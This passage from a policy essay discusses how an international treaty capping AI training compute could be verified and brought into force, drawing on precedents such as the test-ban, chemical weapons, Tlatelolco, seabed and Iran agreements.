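The chemical commission had a deadline because no single state could hold up its treaty, whereas the test ban still needs ratification by nine specific states. The deadline also pressed signatories to ratify. Only citizens of the parties to the chemical convention could serve as inspectors, so a government that failed to ratify in time would lose its nationals' places on the inspection teams. The test-ban commission gives signatories the same vote and data whether or not they ratify.

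An AI treaty should copy the handover but start training inspectors earlier. AI models improve so quickly that it would be too late to discover in the six months between the last ratification and entry into force that a method does not work.

### What an interim AI body would need

The first requirement is a founding decision, which signatories could adopt on the day they sign. The test-ban resolution called for a first meeting within 60 days of the fiftieth signature. For AI, signature by the United States and China would be a better trigger, because a body without them would have few large data centres to practise on. Voting rules would be harder to agree on. Under the MIRI draft, important decisions need both countries' consent, while a two-thirds rule like the test ban's would let the other signatories outvote them. Signatories could use the two-thirds rule for budgets and appointments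 and require American and Chinese consent for any decision involving secrets.

The body would also need immunity from the courts of its host country, so that nobody could use a lawsuit to obtain an inspector's notes about a chip factory. It would need premises, and the Netherlands gave the chemical commission a headquarters building free of charge. It would also need a steady income. If an AI body used the current United Nations scale, the United States and China would together pay about 42 per cent, so either could cause a crisis by stopping its payments. The test-ban resolution takes away a member's vote when it is a year behind on its payments, which is a mild penalty for a state that wants the work to stop.

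Staff may be the scarcest resource. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the top AI companies at about 5,000, and report a common belief that only a few hundred are critical. The test-ban commission alone employs 227 professionals. An AI body would not need many people who could build a leading model, though, because much of its work would be counting chips, reading power meters and checking records. It would need people whom rival governments both trust, and China would not accept an American security clearance as proof of that. The MIRI draft requires both the inspected party and the party requesting the inspection to approve each inspector, and gives the host 24 hours to open a suspected site. Governments could not vet a team in that time, so an interim body should compile lists of approved inspectors beforehand.

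Handling secrets raises a conflict that the older commissions did not face in the same form. The chemical commission planned to keep confidential declarations on a separate computer network from ordinary administration, which would protect them from outsiders. But the MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If an interim body followed the same rule, anything it collected from an American company that volunteered for a trial inspection would go to the Chinese government. During the interim period, inspectors should therefore record only what a test requires, such as whether the number of chips matches the declaration, and leave all other information on site.

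Finally, the body would need permission to enter. The test-ban commission negotiates a facility agreement with each country that hosts a station, covering matters such as maintenance, tax and customs. After nearly thirty years, it has signed agreements with 50 of its 89 host countries, and 42 are in force. Hosting a seismometer is a smaller concession than admitting foreigners to a data centre, so an AI body should not wait for agreements with every country before it starts work.

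Companies would need contracts of their own, and some would resist. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that financial regulators can work through banks, but a company that runs its own chips on its own premises uses no such intermediary.

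### What it could do before states are bound

| Subject | Work possible at once | Work that needs binding consent |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Write manuals, test instruments, pay experts to defeat them | Require every site to use them |
| Inspections | Visit public supercomputers and companies that volunteer | Enter a suspected site at short notice |
| Chips | Estimate stocks from sales and customs records, and check inventories that owners offer | Compel owners to declare, and follow every chip from the factory |
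| Inspectors | Recruit, vet and train them | Give them a right of entry |
| Training runs | Rehearse notices and checks on small runs | Approve, monitor or stop a run |

Suppose Arden invites inspectors to a public supercomputer that it declares to have 10,000 AI chips. The inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, and read the electricity meter. At the Colossus supercomputer's ratio of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, Arden's site should draw about 15 megawatts. If the meter shows 25 megawatts, the extra 10 could power about 6,700 undeclared chips, and the inspectors would have reason to ask Arden to open another room.

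This visit could confirm how many chips a declared building contains and roughly how heavily they are used, but not what they were computing, whether the resulting model was dangerous, or whether Arden had another building elsewhere. Checking what the chips compute requires access to code and data or special devices, and finding another building requires intelligence. A pilot is still worth holding because it would show how long a count takes, which records are missing and what the host refuses to show. Governments can learn those things more easily from a volunteer than in a dispute.

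The interim body could start with few inspectors. If a compute cap depended on watching twenty chip factories, each with a resident team of six, the body would need 120 inspectors, fewer than the chemical commission trained in early 1997. Data centres would need many more, so the body could begin with the factories, where a delay would let untracked chips accumulate fastest.

### How ready the methods are

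*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of checks on large-scale AI work, found that most of the specific technical problems it listed were receiving little or no research in early 2025. This is because adjacent research seldom deals with the kind of deception a treaty inspector may face, in which the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user all cooperate on their government's orders.

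Funding was also small. Donors granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on chips with built-in mechanisms to guarantee how they are used, and expected to give between $2 million and $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of such devices. Together, these sums are at most about a tenth of the test-ban commission's annual budget. The figures exclude work inside companies and governments, and spending may have grown since.

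More money would not remove every delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests pilots first, then attacks by the best available experts (perhaps from intelligence agencies), and only then manufacture of the verification devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that some mechanisms need "serial time", meaning steps that must happen one after another however many people work on them. Suppose each of the three steps takes eight months. The devices would then take two years, which is four months longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to enter into force. If the work began only at signature, the AI treaty could enter into force before its devices existed.

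Belfield places trial audits of data centres in the fifth phase of his plan for an international AI agency and treats full inspections as a long-term goal. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. Most of that delay was political, because the agency had no mandate for inspections of that scope until the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model agreement followed within about two years of the treaty's entry into force, so the precedent is less discouraging than it sounds.

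One government could begin verification work alone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States set up a dedicated verification project, bring in Nvidia through a defence contract, and consider working with Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. The project would develop new devices and adapt older methods such as inspections and satellite observation. It would not have to wait for a treaty, but China would have little reason to trust a device that Nvidia designed for the American government. Chinese experts would have to be able to take the device apart, and an interim body could give them a place to do so.

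### National institutes, evaluators and MIRI's stages

Governments already employ some of the people a verification body would need. The network of national AI safety institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Belfield identifies two routes to an international agency, cooperation among these institutes and the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. The institutes could lend staff and testing methods, as signatories to the test ban treaty nominate inspectors. But their expertise is mainly in how models behave, which is of little help in counting chips. China was also not among the network's founders, so an interim body made up of institute staff would look to Beijing like an American alliance.

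Companies have offered another kind of access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the developer. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). People who are inside a laboratory every day can learn more than occasional visitors. They can see whether it runs the tests it describes, and may notice a training run it has not announced.

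However, these are voluntary promises by two American companies, and either company can end its arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Scher and colleagues propose a much stronger system, in which the United States and China would each supply auditors to selected high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations, to check that nobody was doing banned research. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI let in could show what an outsider needs to see and which trade secrets can stay hidden, but not whether either company would accept an auditor sent by China.

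MIRI's *Summary* of its draft describes steps from present conditions to the full agreement. The United States and China would start by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would track AI hardware and research at home, share limited information and begin research on verification. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most important systems and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to verify them. Finally, they would turn the commitments into a binding agreement that other countries could join.

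The United States and China have not followed this order. The incident channel they announced in September is a middle step, and their November understanding on human control of military AI resembles the opening promise. They have largely not done the domestic groundwork, and neither government appears to have a complete register of the AI chips on its territory. Without one, they could warn each other about accidents but could not make a reliable declaration for anyone to check.

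MIRI gives no dates for the stages and leaves the joint testing to the two governments. It would be better for an interim body to run the tests. Officials who test a method together while relations are good may lose contact after the next dispute over export controls. A permanent staff would keep the equipment, the records and the approved lists of inspectors.

### Could the body keep pace?

A seismic station built in 1996 still measures the right thing for the test-ban commission, because an explosion of a given size shakes the ground as it did then. An AI body would lack this advantage because developers change their methods every year, and a signal that identified a large training run in 2024 may not identify an equally important one later.

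*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains why the nuclear model may not transfer to AI. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material without being able to build a bomb. AI capabilities can't be counted in a similar way, and judging them requires an inspector about as capable as the developer being inspected. An interim body with a few hundred staff is unlikely to reach that level while companies hire from the same small group of people.

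Verifying a compute cap is less demanding for inspectors than judging whether an AI system is dangerous. They need to know where chips are and how much computing they do, and those facts change more slowly than algorithms. A data centre still needs thousands of specialised chips and a large supply of electricity. Inspectors would have to update their figures with each generation of chips, since power use per chip varies, but they would not need a new method. They would have more to inspect each year, because world computing capacity is growing so fast.

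Even with better instruments, a fixed cap would loosen as training becomes more efficient. Only a lower limit, adopted by the parties, can prevent this.

A permanent staff can at least keep the methods current without an amendment to the treaty. The test-ban commission introduced new software for analysing radioactive samples in 2024 and installed five new-generation detectors for radioactive gases in 2025, under a text written in 1996. It cannot update the list of stations in the same way, because the treaty fixes that list. An AI treaty could avoid this restriction by stating what inspectors must be able to establish and leaving the instruments, sites and procedures to manuals. The technical body MIRI proposes would have similar freedom, but only once the agreement was in force. If the founding resolution required the interim body to revise its draft manual every six months, the parties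 could adopt a recent version on the day the agreement entered into force, instead of one as old as the treaty.

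## What should the text provide if its conditions stay unmet?

An interim body can train inspectors and test methods for years, but it cannot bring a treaty into force. If the text requires ratification by both the United States and China and one of them does not ratify, the states that have ratified can only wait, unless the negotiators gave them another option. The test-ban treaty provides for conferences that can urge the missing states to join but cannot change the conditions for entry into force. Negotiators went further in agreements on nuclear weapons in Latin America, mining on the deep seabed and Iran's nuclear programme.

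### Letting each state waive the condition

Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Article 28, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), set four conditions for entry into force. Every eligible state in the region had to ratify the treaty, every outside state responsible for territory there had to ratify one protocol, every nuclear power had to ratify another, and the parties had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA. Cuba, the last state in the region to ratify, did so on 23 October 2002, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*. Under these conditions alone, the treaty could not have entered into force for more than thirty-five years.

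But Article 28 let each signatory waive any of these requirements for itself. If a state waived all of them, the treaty entered into force for that state on the day it deposited the waiver. Mexico and El Salvador had both done so by 22 April 1968, fourteen months after the signing. Eleven such states were enough to set up the treaty's agency. By the start of 1989 the treaty was in force for 23 states, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty*.

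The waiver did not bring in Brazil and Argentina, the two states with the most advanced nuclear programmes. Brazil ratified in 1968 without waiving the conditions, so the treaty did not bind it, and Argentina signed but did not ratify. Both accepted the treaty in full only in 1994, after they began inspecting each other's nuclear sites. The smaller states lost little by going first, since most of them had no prospect of building a bomb.

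A large AI state that waived the condition for a compute cap would give up much more. A rule from Tlatelolco would reduce the risk by letting a party take back its waiver on the day it delivers notice, whereas a party leaving the treaty must give three months' notice. On those terms, Arden could accept a cap before Corvia did and drop it the day it learned that Corvia was preparing a record training run. Such a promise would reassure other states less than full membership, although Arden would at least have to announce the change.

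Waivers also make a treaty's starting date unclear. For the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the Minnesota library gives 22 April 1968 and NTI gives 25 April 1969, probably because NTI counts from the eleventh state. An AI treaty with waivers would have to specify that deadlines, such as the MIRI draft's 120 days for consolidating chips, run separately for each state.

### Changing the terms

By November 1993, sixty states had ratified the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, enough for it to enter into force a year later. Almost all of them were developing countries. The convention also needed the industrial countries that had the money and technology to mine the deep seabed, but most of these had stayed out. They objected to the mining rules themselves, which among other things could oblige companies to share their technology, so a different entry condition would not have persuaded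 them to join.

Governments therefore negotiated a second agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994. The *Agreement on the Implementation of the Seabed Provisions of the 1982 Convention* overrides the original mining rules wherever the two conflict. Any state that ratified the convention afterwards also consented to the new agreement. States that had already ratified could sign under a simplified procedure and became parties a year later unless they objected. The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) lists sixteen states that joined this way, without a second ratification.

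The new agreement needed forty states, including at least seven from a group that had invested in seabed mining, of which five had to be developed countries. No particular country had to be among the seven, so none had a veto. More than forty states had consented by the end of 1995, but they included too few of the developed investors. The Netherlands appears to have become the fifth developed investor to consent on 28 June 1996, and the agreement entered into force a month later without Britain, Canada, Russia or the United States.

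In the meantime, states applied the agreement provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the convention itself took effect. States that had supported the text in the General Assembly were included automatically unless they opted out. Provisional application would have ended on 16 November 1998 if the seven investors had not joined, so states could not rely on it indefinitely. The agreement now has more than 150 parties. The United States, whose objections had done much to prompt the new terms, signed it but never ratified it.

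An AI treaty could stall for similar reasons, for example because China rejected the inspection rules. The ordinary amendment procedure would not help, since it applies only after entry into force. The text should therefore let signatories adopt a revised version of a disputed article before then. The Treaty of Tlatelolco is a partial model, because any signatory can request a meeting of all signatories, including those not yet bound, to discuss amendments.

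### Steps that inspectors confirm

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a political commitment, so it needed no ratification to take effect. Iran, the European Union and six powers, including the United States and China, agreed that Iran would limit its nuclear programme and the others would lift sanctions. The timetable is in EEAS's *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service. Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* gives the dates:

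- On 14 July 2015 the negotiators finished the text, and domestic reviews in Iran and the United States began.
- On 18 October, ninety days after the UN Security Council had endorsed it, the deal came into effect and governments began their legal preparations.
- On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps, and the other side lifted the sanctions.

The last step was simultaneous. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad before receiving relief. The EU had already adopted a regulation lifting its sanctions, which would apply only from the day of confirmation, and the American president had issued waivers on the same terms. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, seven earlier resolutions lapsed as soon as the Council received the inspectors' report, so no government could delay the relief with another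 vote. An AI agreement could copy this part almost directly. Congress could pass a cap that applies to American companies only from the day inspectors report that Chinese companies have stopped, and China could pass the same law with the countries reversed.

The resolution also made it easy to bring the sanctions back. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto, as they could under the Council's normal procedure.

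The deal started well but held up poorly. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China disputed that this was valid. Inspectors could verify whether Iran was complying, but nothing in the deal could make the United States keep its own commitments.

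### One power in, one out

Suppose an AI treaty opens for signature on 1 January 2028 and must be ratified by Arden, Corvia and twenty other states. Arden ratifies in July and the other twenty by December. On 1 July 2029, eighteen months after opening, Corvia still has not ratified. If the text has no remedy, the treaty is not in force for anyone. A fixed cap has also loosened about fivefold, by the earlier estimate of algorithmic progress.

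The text could drop the requirement that Corvia join on that date. The cap would then bind Arden alone, and Corvia would have known this since 2028. In the earlier bargaining example, the outsider gained 5 points from a cap on its rival and only 4 from a cap on both, so Corvia would do best to wait for the date.

Loosening a condition over time is safer when the treaty can work without the missing state. For example, if Kyoto's threshold had fallen from 55 to 44 per cent after five years, the protocol could have started in 2003 without Russia. An AI treaty could lower the twenty other ratifications required to ten after a year, while still requiring both powers to ratify before the cap takes effect.

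A vote would let the ratifying states decide with information that the negotiators lacked, such as whether Corvia's legislature had set a date for its own decision. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 provided for such a decision. If its main threshold remained unmet, a lower one applied for a provisional start in 2008. If that also went unmet, the UN Secretary-General was to invite the ratifying governments to decide whether to put the agreement into force among themselves, according to Article 39(3) as quoted by ITTO, the organisation that administers the agreement.

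The 2006 tropical timber agreement entered into force under its ordinary condition, not a fallback, in December 2011, nearly six years after its adoption, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2006). The governments lost little by waiting because they had extended the previous agreement from 1994, as the International Tropical Timber Council's *Extension Of The International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1994* records, but an AI treaty would have no predecessor to extend.

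If a two-thirds majority could bring the whole AI treaty into force, fourteen of the twenty-one ratifying states could impose the cap on Arden, even if none of them had an AI industry. The decision should therefore bind only the states that vote for it, as the phrase "among themselves" provides in the timber agreement. Arden would then probably accept the lighter duties and refuse the cap.

Tiered entry into force would produce much the same result without a meeting. Incident reporting could start after five ratifications, and shared testing and data centre declarations after ten, including one of the two powers. The cap would need both powers to ratify. By July 2029 the first two groups of duties would have been in force for several months and inspectors would be working in Arden. Corvia could still block the cap but nothing else. Governments might settle for the lower tiers, so the text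 could copy the seabed agreement's expiry date and end signatories' access to shared tests after, say, three years unless they ratify.

The last option is to let the cap bind each power only while the other observes it. Corvia would not have to ratify if it accepted the limit in writing and admitted inspectors. Both powers would stop on the same day, as in the Iran deal, and inspectors would check every ninety days. This would solve the problem in July 2029 if Corvia's government were willing but its legislature slow to ratify, though it would achieve nothing if Corvia did not want a cap.

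| Rule | In force on 1 July 2029 | Corvia's position |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Nothing | Can block the whole treaty |
| Requirement for Corvia expires | Everything, with Arden capped alone | Gains by waiting |
| Vote of ratifying states | Probably the lighter duties, some time after the vote | Cannot predict what the others will do |
| Tiers | The lighter duties, since late 2028 or early 2029 | Can block only the cap |
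| Mutual cap | The cap, if Corvia accepts it and inspectors confirm | Can take part before ratifying |

A mutual cap also needs a default for when inspectors cannot reach a conclusion. If the cap continues until they prove a breach, Corvia could hide a breach and keep training while Arden remains restrained. If the cap lapses unless inspectors renew their confirmation every ninety days, Corvia can end it by obstructing them, but Arden never has to rely on trust for longer than that. The second default is better because a lead of perhaps six months is at stake.

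It does make the cap fragile. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of failing for an innocent reason, such as a dispute over visas, the cap has about a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of surviving eight checks, or two years. If a failed check instead leads to a second within thirty days, with the same independent chance of failing, and the cap ends only when both fail, its chance of surviving rises to about 98 per cent.

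### When a key state leaves

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty stays in force even if withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless its text says otherwise. A required party's withdrawal does not automatically end it either. If Corvia joined, bringing the cap into force, and withdrew two years later, the cap would still bind Arden.

Arden could withdraw too, but under the MIRI draft it would have to wait twelve months and give up its AI chips. It could instead invoke Article 62, which allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that a likely case would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. However, Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone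 negotiating an AI treaty would foresee this one. Courts are also reluctant to accept the argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected it when Hungary tried to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from any one of the five powers ended the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later. No party stayed bound while Japan expanded its navy, but the rule let Japan end the limits for everyone. Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, if a new nuclear power arises after the treaty has entered into force throughout the region, a party that never waived the condition on nuclear powers may ask to suspend the treaty for itself alone, until the new power accepts the relevant protocol. No party appears to have used this provision, even after North Korea's first nuclear test in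 2006.

The MIRI draft relies on deterring parties from leaving. It would allow the remaining parties to use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against a former party that tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention switches inside chip clusters that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. But the draft has no provision ending the cap if either country leaves. As Article XIV is worded, amendments need only the consensus of the Executive Council. If China left before the council had gained other members, the United States could rewrite the agreement for every remaining party.

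An AI agreement would therefore need to add a rule on which departures suspend the cap, for whom, and which duties continue. The clause below combines such a rule with tiers, a mutual cap and a meeting of the ratifying states. As in the earlier examples, Articles 4 to 6 cover incident reports, data centre declarations and notice of training runs, and Article 7 sets the cap. Annex B names the United States and China.

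Under a model clause, Articles 4, 5 and 6 enter into force on the thirtieth day after ten States have ratified the treaty. Article 7 applies once the Director-General reports that both States named in Annex B have accepted its limit in writing and are observing it, and the Director-General must renew this report every ninety days. If Article 7 does not apply eighteen months after the treaty opens for signature, the ratifying States and the Annex B States must meet within thirty days, and they may adopt a revised Article 7 that binds only the States that accept it. If the Director-General cannot renew the report, inspectors must repeat the check within thirty days. If the second check also fails, or if an Annex B State gives notice of withdrawal, any other State may suspend Article 7 for itself until the Director-General renews the report. Suspension does not affect Articles 4, 5 and 6.

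Paragraph 4 lets Arden respond to Corvia's notice at once, without leaving the treaty or losing its chips. Smaller states could stay under the cap if they preferred. The paragraph also makes a long notice period more acceptable, because a government that can suspend the duty that endangers it has less need to withdraw quickly.

### How the limits end

Governments will hesitate to start a cap if they cannot see how it would end. Finke's paper addresses this question but does not discuss entry into force. It assumes that China and the NATO members have agreed to a training compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft, and that some less capable states have not joined. Finke reviewed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

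Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope is a more accurate condition, but experts do not agree on what would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by the end of that term, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

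A party could also withdraw for extraordinary reasons on four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that started building one. The MIRI draft's notice period is three times as long. Finke recommends the withdrawal clause largely because capable states might stay outside the agreement, and would omit it if none did.

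If a cap cannot start until every capable state has joined, the parties have less need for an exit clause. But a government may refuse to ratify a treaty that has such a strict entry condition and no way to leave, so removing the withdrawal clause could keep the cap from starting. If suspension also applied when an outsider began to catch up, it would address the danger Finke describes without requiring parties to withdraw.

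States that can block entry into force may also be able to veto later decisions about the limits. Finke's plan ends the limits unless the parties agree to extend them, so a government that joined reluctantly can wait five years and refuse. The MIRI draft sets no end date, and either the United States or China can refuse to relax the limits. A hesitant government would find Finke's version easier to ratify, while one that fears superintelligence would get more protection from MIRI's. Finke suggests that agreement among a designated group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. If drafters used the list of required parties as that group, they would have to decide again whether each one should be able to hold up the others.

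They would also have to decide when the five years begin. If the period began at signature, and ratification took as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the cap would apply for only nine months. The period should begin on the day the cap first binds both powers. The interim body could start drafting the relaxation conditions before then, so that governments could read a first version while deciding whether to ratify.
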